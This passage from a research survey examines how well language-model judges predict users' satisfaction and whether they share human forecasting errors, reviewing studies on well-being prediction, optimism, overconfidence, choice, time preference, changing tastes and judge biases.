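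The researchers fitted two standard statistical formulas to 80% of the people and tested them on the rest. The formulas were off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B and 1.80 for Gemma 3 27B, with Claude 3.5 Haiku in between. The formulas had an advantage because they were fitted to other people's reported satisfaction in the same survey, but they were still not much better than the best models. Most of the models' error therefore probably reflects how little a profile reveals about someone's satisfaction.

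These averages don't show whether each prediction was too high or too low. To find errors that consistently went in one direction, Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared how strongly each fact about a person was related to reported and predicted satisfaction, holding the other facts constant.

The models gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had over their lives. They also underestimated the effect of income. In the survey, satisfaction rises steeply from the second to the tenth step of the income ladder. The models gave too much weight to education and to how important people thought democracy was. According to the 2025 preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, only Claude 3.5 Haiku did not predict that satisfaction rises strongly with education. All four models correctly linked unemployment and poor health to lower satisfaction but exaggerated both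 effects.

The errors by country were larger. After adjusting for people's individual circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions for other countries were mostly within half a point of the United States, and Llama's were within 0.2, although the profiles named the country. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru reported more satisfaction than their circumstances would suggest, but the models did not predict this. The models predicted only slightly below-average satisfaction for Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest adjusted scores.

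GPT-4o mini and Llama had their smallest average error in the Netherlands and their largest in Ethiopia. In general, the weights that models gave to people's circumstances were more accurate for richer countries with more internet users, probably because most training text comes from richer places. For example, income matters more to satisfaction in poorer countries, but all four models gave it nearly the same effect everywhere. An evaluator who tested a judge only on American users could therefore miss large errors. Averaging over all countries could also hide errors, because overestimates in some could cancel underestimates in others.

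### Does this resemble focalism?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models rely on how people talk about a good life. People often treat education as a mark of success, so a model may learn a stronger link between education and satisfaction than the survey supports.

Researchers tested whether wording alone can sway predictions by giving the models made-up research papers. One set linked listening to unicorn voices with higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with lower satisfaction. The researchers then added to the profiles habits that the papers had not covered and whose wording lay between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. The satisfaction predicted by GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama fell gradually as the wording moved from unicorn voices towards dinosaur companions, while Claude's predictions changed much less. When the researchers swapped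 the two effects in the papers, the direction of the shift reversed.

The experiment shows that similar wording alone can change a prediction. It is weaker evidence about education, because similarity is the only basis a model has for predictions about imaginary habits. A person who had read the same papers might well guess the same way.

The models' error only partly resembles focalism. Both errors give too much weight to things that come easily to mind, but focalism comes from attending to one thing and forgetting the rest, and the models were given a whole profile. The models also underrated income, even though it's one of the first things people mention when they discuss a good life.

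The exaggerated effects of unemployment and poor health look more like the impact bias that people show for bad events. But neither comparison can establish that the models inherited human errors, because the models predicted people's present satisfaction rather than their future feelings, and the study did not ask people to make predictions from the same profiles. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest testing predictions of change over time next. The survey's links between circumstances and satisfaction may also be a poor basis for advice. More educated people may be only slightly more satisfied than others with the same income and health, but a degree could still improve someone's life by raising her income.

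Giving a model a relevant fact only partly corrected its predictions. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe then correctly fell below those for the United States, but not far enough. This still worked better than Bini and colleagues' summary of research on human errors. Predictions for Latin American countries also changed, although the added sentence did not mention them, so a developer who corrects a judge for one group of users should check its predictions for other groups.

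### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to compare a language model's forecast of how people will feel with both those people's own forecasts and what they later felt. All three are needed to tell whether the model makes the same error as those people.

*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* compares people's predictions with their later feelings but doesn't test a model. Its participants could tell which days and events would make them feel better or worse than usual. When they predicted the next day or week, they slightly overestimated both their positive and their negative feelings. If people's errors about ordinary advice are equally small, a model judge could reproduce them and do little harm, so it would matter more whether the judge amplifies them.

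*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) tests predictions of behaviour rather than feelings. In its study of digital programmes for changing health habits, language models and human raters predicted what people described in short scenarios would do. The models' predictions matched real behaviour about as well as the raters' did, but neither fully matched it. The paper attributes this to the gap between imagining an action and carrying it out. Some raters said afterwards that they would have needed to know more about the people. Because the raters were predicting for others, the study can't show whether the models shared the mistakes that people make about themselves.

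The experiment by Charpentier and colleagues already provides the human data for the missing comparison, because the same 56 volunteers rated both how they expected to feel and how they felt. A researcher could show a model a few of each volunteer's earlier ratings and ask it to predict how that person would feel after winning or losing each amount. If the predictions for large amounts were closer to the volunteers' expected feelings than to their experienced ones, the model would be making the same error as the volunteers.

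## Tests of how models predict outcomes, choices and changing tastes

A model judge that correctly predicts how people feel after success and failure can still misjudge advice, because it also has to predict which will happen. If someone asks a chatbot for an exercise routine, their satisfaction in three months depends on whether the routine works, whether they keep it up, and whether they still care about being fit. Researchers have tested models on all three kinds of prediction, but in separate studies that seldom asked people the same questions.

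### Whether things will go well

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, health and public policy. In one, a person has begun exercising at home three times a week. The first two weeks have gone well, but the person's schedule sometimes changes unpredictably. The researchers asked 16 models for the probability that the person will keep exercising and, in a separate prompt, for the probability that the person won't. The two answers should add up to 100, and the score is the amount by which they miss:

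score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The paper counts a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. In separate scenarios that stated the true rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated that rate and scored zero.

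This score detects overclaiming, meaning that a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, rather than optimism in the ordinary sense. The paper's opening example is a model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its score is 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which counts as pessimism even though the forecast sounds hopeful. A model that gave every start-up a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would score 0, however many of them failed. A model that added ten points to the probability of any outcome, good or bad, would score +20.

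Cho and Koshiyama partly answer this objection by splitting the score into two components, which measure how far the average estimates of success and failure each lie above 50. They report the components for six models, from a smaller set of runs. An optimist in the usual sense would put success above 50 and failure below it, and none of the six models does this. The last column of the table averages P(success) with 100 − P(failure), which cancels any overstatement that affects both answers equally.

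| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Score | Chance of success after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

The paper describes GPT-5.4-mini's result as inflation of both estimates rather than optimism, which seems right. But the same problem affects the other labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic even though they rated failure as more likely than success. Haiku's and Sonnet's scores are almost 14 points apart and on opposite sides of zero, yet both models put the chance of success at 47% once the inflation is cancelled out. The scenarios are invented, so there are no real outcomes to show whether 47% is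 too high or too low. The paper also doesn't compare the models with people, so it can't show that any model inherited human errors.

Overclaiming could still distort a test of a judge. If a model tends to give a high probability to whatever outcome the question mentions, it will predict more satisfaction when asked how likely the user is to be satisfied than when asked how likely she is to be dissatisfied. An evaluator could then mistake an effect of wording for a forecasting error. Asking both ways and averaging, as in the last column, would remove most of this effect.

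In a small extra test, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action in ten scenarios and, separately, the alternative. This is closer to what a judge does. Six of the seven had negative scores, and GPT-5.4's was −37.4. These scores show only that the models recommended neither option strongly. The paper attributes them to caution about acting, but the formula treats the two ratings alike, so a model that gave 20 to acting and 43 to not acting would get the same score as one that gave the reverse.

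### What training and warnings change

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with the chat versions that developers made from them. The chat version scored lower in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and higher in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The score rose from −17.5 to +36.0 in the one Gemma pair and fell slightly in the one Mistral pair. The two models in each pair share their pretraining, so whatever the developer did afterwards probably caused the change.

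The comparison covers instruction tuning as well as any training on preferences, so it can't show that human raters were responsible. Some of the change may also come from models learning to answer questions at all. The smallest Llama base model scored −33.7, so its two estimates added up to only 66 on average, and the two largest gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time. Itzhak and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretraining mattered more than later training, but they varied only the instruction data and measured other biases.

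The researchers then warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, or by 3.6 points before rounding. The researchers compare this drop with the model's score of 10 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias. But the two figures aren't in the same units, because the score adds two estimates. If the estimates of success and failure each fell by 3.6 points, the score fell by 7.2.

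It isn't clear that a lower score would be an improvement. A model correcting genuine optimism should lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure. If it moved each by five points, its score would stay the same even though its forecasts had changed a good deal. Stating the real rate in the prompt did work in the control scenarios, so a developer who knows how many people keep up an exercise routine would do better to give the judge that number than to warn it about optimism.

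### Confidence in their own answers

Overconfidence is easier to measure when the questions have correct answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models answered them and estimated the probability that each answer was right. All five overestimated their accuracy. The gap was about 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 and about 60 for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o and two Llama models in between. People recruited online got 66% of a sample of the questions right, about the same as GPT-4o, and thought they had got 70% right.

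The gap between people and models came from the questions they were less sure about. When people said they were certain, they were right 81% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as GPT-4o was when it was certain. But each 10-point drop in confidence came with a drop in accuracy of only about 5 points for people, compared with about 25 for GPT-4o and o1. At that rate, a model that is right 80% of the time when fully confident would be right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. People who said they were guessing were right slightly more than half the time.

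On average, then, the models made the same error as people, but theirs was larger. It is less certain that they got it from people. Across questions, the average confidence of people and of models had a correlation of only 0.08, so the models were not unsure about the same questions as people. The correlation should have been much higher if the models had copied human confidence closely. The models are also old now, and confidence about a reasoning question may differ from confidence about a user's future.

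A second experiment in the study suggests how a user and a judge could come to share an error. People answered a question, saw a model's answer, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by roughly 6 to 7 points but raised their confidence by more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 if they also saw how confident the model was. A user who has just read confident advice may therefore expect more from it than she otherwise would. If a judge reads the same confident answer and reacts the same way, the answer itself caused the shared error, as the false claim about 8K did.

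### What people will choose

Good advice can fail because the user doesn't follow it, or follows only the easy part. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict people's choices between gambles. For example, someone might choose between a sure $5 and an even chance of $12. The gamble has an expected value of $6 (the prize multiplied by its probability), so a person who always maximised expected value would take it, but many people prefer the sure $5.

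The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered in an earlier study. They described the options to five models and asked what a person would choose. The table gives correlations for predictions that the models made after reasoning step by step:

| | With the higher expected value | With people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
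| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always pick the gamble with the higher expected value, but they did so less often. Part of the difference between the correlations with expected value, 0.94 for the model's predictions and 0.48 for people's choices, comes from the format. The models named a single option, while the human figure is the percentage of people who chose it, and percentages can't match an all-or-nothing rule as closely. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict percentages instead, their correlation with expected value was only slightly lower.

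Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated only 0.28 with expected value, but their correlation with people's actual choices was also lower, at 0.48. Reasoning therefore improved the predictions overall, even though it made the imagined person too rational. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen. The model could evidently make less rational predictions, but it didn't when the prompt described a human.

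The second half of the study tested the reverse task, inferring what people like from what they choose. It reused an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017), in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each indicated that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over a pair of others is strong evidence, while taking it when nothing else was available is weak evidence. People's rankings almost exactly matched those derived by assuming that the chooser was rational. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97.

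In a harder version of the test, the items were electric shocks, and people's rankings departed further from the rational ones. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the closest rational formula. Where people and the formula differed, the model was closer to people.

These results make the assumption that people choose rationally a good candidate for an inherited error. People don't choose very rationally, but they interpret other people's choices as rational, and much of what they write explains why somebody did something. A model trained on such explanations could learn the assumption from them. Preference training could strengthen it, because most raters judge advice meant for someone else and may assume that person will act on it sensibly.

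However, Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles that others would choose, so nobody knows whether people would have made the models' mistake on the same problems. The models may simply have been doing arithmetic, since a model that reasons step by step about prizes and probabilities has most likely learned to multiply them and may do so whatever the question. Asking people to predict the same choices would help to decide between this explanation and inherited human error. If the models' mistakes matched people's on the problems where neither followed expected value, arithmetic couldn't explain them.

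The assumption matters most when advice depends on effort. Suppose a judge compares a demanding exercise plan with a modest one for a user. Her eventual rating will be 5 if she keeps to the demanding plan and 2 if she gives up. For the modest plan, the ratings are 4 and 3. If 30% of people like her keep to the demanding plan and 80% keep to the modest one, the expected ratings are 2.9 and 3.8. If the judge uses a 90% persistence rate for both plans, it predicts 4.7 and 3.9 and wrongly picks the demanding plan. Users may also overestimate their persistence when they make New Year's resolutions.

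### Rewards now or later

Sticking to a plan usually means giving up something now for a benefit later. Psychologists measure people's willingness to do this with choices such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. *LLM economicus?* (2024) uses the standard formula for the results:

value today = amount / (1 + k × delay)

A higher k means less patience. If the delay is measured in days, $100 in 30 days is worth about $77 today at a k of 0.01 and about $97 at a k of 0.001.

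In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the 27-question version to seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in September 2026. All seven gave patient answers, with typical values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006. Telling them in a second message to imagine being under pressure and answer again made them much less patient, raising k 12.6-fold on average. The same sentence at the start of a fresh conversation raised k only 2.8-fold and had little effect on three of the models.

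The researchers conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If an evaluator asks a judge about a user's preference now and then, in the same conversation, about her preference in a month, the judge may change its verdict just because it was asked again. The evaluator should ask the two questions in separate conversations.

The test closest to a judge's position is in *EconEvals* (2025), where 16 models chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Their choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 4.9% for GPT-5 and 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. At any of these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth more than $99 today. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now retired, was fairly consistent from one choice to the next.

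Choosing between money now and money later as a bank would is reasonable, since a user who wants cash sooner can often borrow it. But such choices would poorly predict what she will do or how she will feel while waiting. A judge that applied the same patience to effort and discomfort would overrate advice that leads to a miserable first month and a distant reward. Impatient raters might underrate the same advice, in which case the judge's error would be the opposite of theirs. No one has tested whether this happens when models judge advice.

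Older results show the opposite, which is a reason not to treat patience as a fixed trait of language models. In *LLM economicus?*, every model tested in 2024 discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o, like people, valued rewards less the longer they were delayed, with the value falling steeply at first and then levelling off. This curve fitted larger models better. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 in a month, yet prefer $110 in 13 months to $100 in 12.

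Some of the disagreement may come from models answering different questions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports a chatbot's explanation of its answers to a series of choices between a few cents sooner and 20 cents later. The chatbot wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated how impatient people usually are. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. But a prompt that asks which option "you" would choose leaves unclear whether the model should choose well, predict what a typical person would choose or play the part of one, and each could give a different k.

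### When the user's tastes have changed

What the user will want may be the hardest of these things to predict. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a user's preferences have changed. Language models wrote six months of chat history for each of 360 imaginary users. In one history, a restaurant owner going through a break-up asks to be comforted with stories. Later events, including a fire at her restaurant, lead her to prefer practical steps. When she panics before a radio debate, the model being tested has to pick the best of five replies. One tells a story, one gives three steps, and the others suit preferences she never had.

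The task resembles judging, since the model ranks replies by how well they suit a particular person. The November 2026 version has 4,245 questions and results for 25 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall that low because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the chat history, which removed the questions with an obvious answer.

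When a preference had changed, the outdated one accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. All 25 models were above 25%, but the excess is small and depends on which of three models generated the question. The share was 38.2% for questions generated by o3, 25.7% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two generated more than three-quarters of the benchmark, and on their questions the tested models chose the outdated preference about as often as any other wrong reply.

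Models also did only slightly worse on changed preferences (25.1% right) than on unchanged ones (27.9%), so most of their difficulty was in working out what the user liked in the first place.

A follow-up with two newer models gives stronger evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues cut the history down to the conversations showing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones showing the new preference. GPT-6 Astra got 27.0% right and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated preference on 76 questions, about half of its mistakes, and Gemini 4 Argon did so on 47, slightly more than half. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user says what she now prefers, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

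So these models could use a change in preference that the user had stated, but often failed to infer one from what had happened to her. An event such as a fire may not reveal how a person will want to be comforted, so the researchers tested whether people could infer the new preferences. For 60 questions, they showed three people the old preference and the user's messages about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference 87% of the time. On the 42 questions where all three people picked it, the 25 original models averaged only 30%. The people had an easier task, because they saw the old preference written out and didn't have to find it in months of chat.

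Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 43% when it saw only ten messages selected by searching the user's history. A search for the user's taste in comfort misses a message about a fire, for example, because the message contains no words about storytelling. Many judges have even less information because they see only the conversation they are scoring.

### How close this is to projection bias

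A model that recommends stories to someone who now wants practical steps gives an earlier taste too much weight, much as people with projection bias do. But the model has missed a change that already happened, while projection bias is an error about future changes, which people can make even when they know what they like today. A judge could therefore pass *HorizonBench* and still assume that today's preferences will last. It could also fail the test but correctly predict that a new parent will soon care less about late nights.

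The benchmark comes with human data that could test projection bias directly. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to set how often life events should change an imaginary user's tastes. Participants rated 52 everyday preferences from 1 to 7 and predicted their own ratings in each later survey. They also named an event they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Li and colleagues say that projection bias should make people's forecasts vary less over time than their later ratings, but they don't report the comparison. Of the 160 participants, 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, so the comparison would show whether the kind of people whose verdicts train reward models have this bias.

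Forecasts of no change wouldn't by themselves prove projection bias. Suppose half of new parents come to like quiet evenings one point more, the other half like them one point less, and nobody can tell in advance which parents will do which. The best forecast for each parent is no change, even though every parent changes. Projection bias requires people to underestimate a shift that is predictable on average, as when new parents predict that their liking for late nights will fall by one point and it falls by three.

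A researcher would also have to allow for ratings that change for reasons unrelated to the event. In the survey, 17.5% of the events that took place were followed by a change of at least three points in two to five of the six related preferences. Some people's ratings might have changed that much anyway, because they were in a different mood or read the scale differently the second time. Participants also reported which of their planned events had not happened, and their ratings before and after those would show how much ratings change without the event.

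## Comparisons of judges' verdicts with users' own ratings

Most of the tests described so far used invented scenarios or imaginary users. To find out whether judges share users' errors, we first need to know how well they predict real users' ratings of the answers they get. A judge and a group of users might both rate advice 0.8 points too high on average just because both tend to give high ratings. If the judge's verdicts are otherwise unrelated to the users' ratings, it won't overrate the same answers as they do, and it will affect training differently.

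### Researchers rating a research tool

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with ratings from users of MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on the scientific literature. The tool infers a researcher's profile from papers she picks, suggests ways to tailor a report to her, and then writes it. Twenty-one computer scientists each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview. They rated the statements in their profiles, the suggestions, and how well the reports carried out the suggestions they had accepted. Of their 1,044 ratings, 73% were favourable.

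The research team sorted the complaints by type and tested judges on the nine most common. One type was about profiles that wrongly applied a detail of a single paper to all the user's work. Others were about suggestions that narrowed the report too much, or reports that were too vague. For each type, the test set contained every output that a user had disliked for that reason, each with two outputs that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and the other the closest in style to the disliked output.

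Four LLM judges saw the material the user had seen, a definition of the quality in question and six examples, then predicted whether the user had liked each output. Users had liked two-thirds of the outputs in each set, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right 67% of the time. No judge did significantly better than that on any type of complaint. Giving the judges fewer examples, or simply asking whether the user would be satisfied, didn't help.

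This result is weaker evidence against judges than it sounds. Suppose users like two-thirds of outputs, and a judge flags half of the outputs they dislike and a quarter of those they like. The judge is right 67% of the time, the same as if it always answered "liked". But if it had to choose between a liked and a disliked output, guessing whenever it had flagged both or neither, it would pick the liked one about 63% of the time. A judge could therefore fail this test and still give some useful information in training, where it usually compares answers.

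The sets could also be small, since Balepur and colleagues required only 50 examples. With 60 outputs, a judge would need to get about 47 right, or 78%, to beat the 67% baseline at the usual 5% significance level. They also corrected for running many tests, which raises the required score further.

Some users also rejected true statements about parts of their papers they didn't care about, and a judge could hardly guess from the papers which parts those were. The study did not ask other researchers to predict the same ratings, so it can't show whether people would have predicted them better than the judges did.

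The automated evaluation before the interviews shows how a judge can overlook this kind of preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing on behalf of simulated users, chose tailored suggestions over general ones in 91–95% of comparisons. In a pilot study with five real users, people liked the two kinds about equally often. The pilot was very small, but the judge was choosing suggestions that matched a profile, and those may not be the ones the person wants.

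The researchers gave all of these ratings just after receiving the reports, before using them in their work. Balepur and colleagues point out that users have to predict how useful such a tool will be, and that its benefits are hard to predict. A judge that matched the ratings perfectly would therefore have matched the users' predictions, including any mistakes in them.

### Complaints that a judge doesn't anticipate

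Users also show dissatisfaction during a conversation, by correcting the chatbot or repeating a request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a judge would value an answer that fixed a real user's complaint. They collected complaints from public chat records and left out matters of personal taste, such as asking for a pasta recipe and later wanting it to be vegan. The remaining complaints should have applied to anyone asking the same question.

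A model then revised each criticised answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged which revision was better, without seeing the complaint. The researchers repeated the procedure using simulated complaints and errors they had planted in good answers to hard technical questions.

The table covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other revision did not. A good judge should nearly always prefer the fixed answer in these cases.

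| Source of the problem | Revising model | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% |

The figures for real complaints depend on a model correctly judging which revisions fixed the problem. When people checked a sample of its judgments, Cohen's kappa for their agreement with the model was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real complaints. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so many of the real cases may be mislabelled.

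Across all the real complaints, whether or not the revisions worked, the judge preferred the Gemini revision made with the complaint 32.5% of the time, almost the same as the 34.0% in the table. Either the judge gave hardly any weight to the fix, or the cases were often mislabelled. For Qwen's revisions, the preference rose from 35.0% overall to 54.0% in the table, so the fix evidently made some difference there.

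The tests with planted errors are better evidence, and they show that the judge could detect the errors. When it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse on pairs of revisions, which differed in many other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gives too much weight to style. In a further experiment, they had Gemini 3 Flash revise again the revisions that still contained the error, once with the complaint and once without it. In 123 cases, only the version made with the complaint fixed the error, and the judge preferred that version in 34.2% of those cases.

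Models were also worse judges of problems they couldn't have found themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it preferred the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only after seeing the complaint. A developer who has a model judge its own drafts may therefore miss problems that users would point out.

No user in this study saw either revision. The annotators found the long technical answers too hard to compare, so nobody checked the judge's preferences by hand. The experiment shows that a judge can overlook a reason for dissatisfaction, but it doesn't measure how satisfied anyone would have been.

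### Where judges do predict satisfaction

Judges have done better in web search. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used data from people who had searched for information and rated how useful each page they opened was. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the users' ratings at 0.35 to 0.43 across three datasets. In one of these datasets, outside annotators had rated the same pages. Their ratings correlated with the users' at 0.35, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4o, but were slightly closer to the users' ratings on average.

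This evidence suggests that people also find it hard to predict how someone else will rate something, and that a language model judge can do about as well as they do. But GPT-4o's prompt included how long the user had read each page, which is already part of her reaction to it, and whether she had stopped searching afterwards. A judge of AI advice often lacks this kind of information.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-3.5's usefulness ratings could help predict satisfaction with a whole search. They added the ratings to a statistical model that otherwise used only behaviour, such as clicks. In a laboratory study where users rated their own satisfaction, this improved the predictions more than adding annotators' relevance ratings did. It also improved predictions for a search company's records from 2024, raising the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.531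 to 0.592. The satisfaction ratings in those records came from experts who reviewed each search, so the second result shows only that GPT-3.5's ratings helped predict the experts' ratings.

A judge might also improve if it were given more information about the person. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 verdicts from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of AI answers and could choose either one or neither. The researchers showed a judge between one and eight of an annotator's past verdicts, sometimes with her spoken reasons, and had it predict her verdicts on new pairs. Their recommended setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight verdicts and reasons, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness.

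Across all settings and four models, the average gains were only 2.8 and 1.4 points. Examples from the right annotator helped more than examples from someone else, so the judges learned something about that annotator in particular. But the method did not reliably beat always guessing the annotator's most common verdict. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges matched her about 36–37% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected from random guessing among three options.

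He and colleagues did not have annotators judge the same pairs twice, so it's unclear how consistent they were and how high a judge's accuracy could go. The annotators also rated other people's conversations, not their own. Developers use verdicts like these for training, but a judge that learned to imitate them would have no information about how the users themselves felt.

### Which biases judges share with people

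Researchers have catalogued many features of an answer or prompt that sway judges but shouldn't. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested nine such biases in October 2026. They changed one feature at a time, such as the order of the two answers, and measured the share of verdicts that changed. To separate bias from inconsistency, they subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

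The table compares what sways people to the results for five judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. The last row comes from earlier research.

| Bias | What sways the verdict | In people | In the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Order of the answers | Yes | Almost gone |
| Length | Padding | Yes, but less than in early judges | Padding counts against an answer |
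| Bandwagon | A claim about what most people prefer | Yes | No clear bias |
| Authority | An invented citation | Yes | Still present |
| Tone | Emotional wording | Yes | Still present |
| Own outputs | Which model wrote the answer | No direct equivalent | Not tested |

Results about language model judges go out of date quickly. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o, but at most 6 more for any of the newer judges. The preference for length has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges were less likely to pick the better answer after the researchers padded it.

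A judge model's preference for its own outputs is the clearest case of a bias peculiar to models. People can favour their own work too, but a paid rater normally hasn't written either answer, so the judge can't have copied this bias from raters. It could still favour its own style because raters had once rewarded that style.

A bias that people also have isn't necessarily inherited from them. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Two of these, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are adapted from Qwen3.8-27B. Telling them that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26 and 27 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen itself. All three have the same pretraining, so either the adaptation or the way the models return a verdict must have increased the bias, though the researchers can't say which.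 Typed decision models cost a small fraction of what other judges do, so developers may use them widely.

The catalogue of judges' biases is probably incomplete. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had one language model search for biases in others by rewriting wrong answers to make them more tempting. It found 48 biases in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 19 in the largest, including a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. But the study counted any rise in a judge's error rate as a bias, however small, so some of these may be due to chance.

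None of the biases in the catalogue is in itself a forecasting error, because the tests for them don't compare a judge's verdict with the user's rating after she has acted. A judge unaffected by order, length or majority opinion could still overestimate how much a buyer will enjoy 8K.

Some of these biases could still cause forecasting errors. Position bias mostly adds noise if the developer shuffles the order of the answers. Length bias is more likely to cause them, because a judge that favours longer lists of places to visit may overestimate how much a traveller will gain from the extra places. Tone is harder to classify, because a cheerful answer may please the user when she reads it but make no difference a month later. A judge that rewarded cheerfulness could therefore predict her immediate rating correctly but not her later one.

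### What agreement with people rewards

Developers usually test a judge by how often it agrees with human verdicts. Feng and colleagues argue that those verdicts are a poor standard, since people disagree with one another and favour answers that match their false beliefs. They cite two well-known sets of comparisons in which annotators agreed only 63% and 66% of the time. In their own study, the human verdict changed for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones when the two answers were shown in reverse order. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order. On a larger set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of hard pairs.

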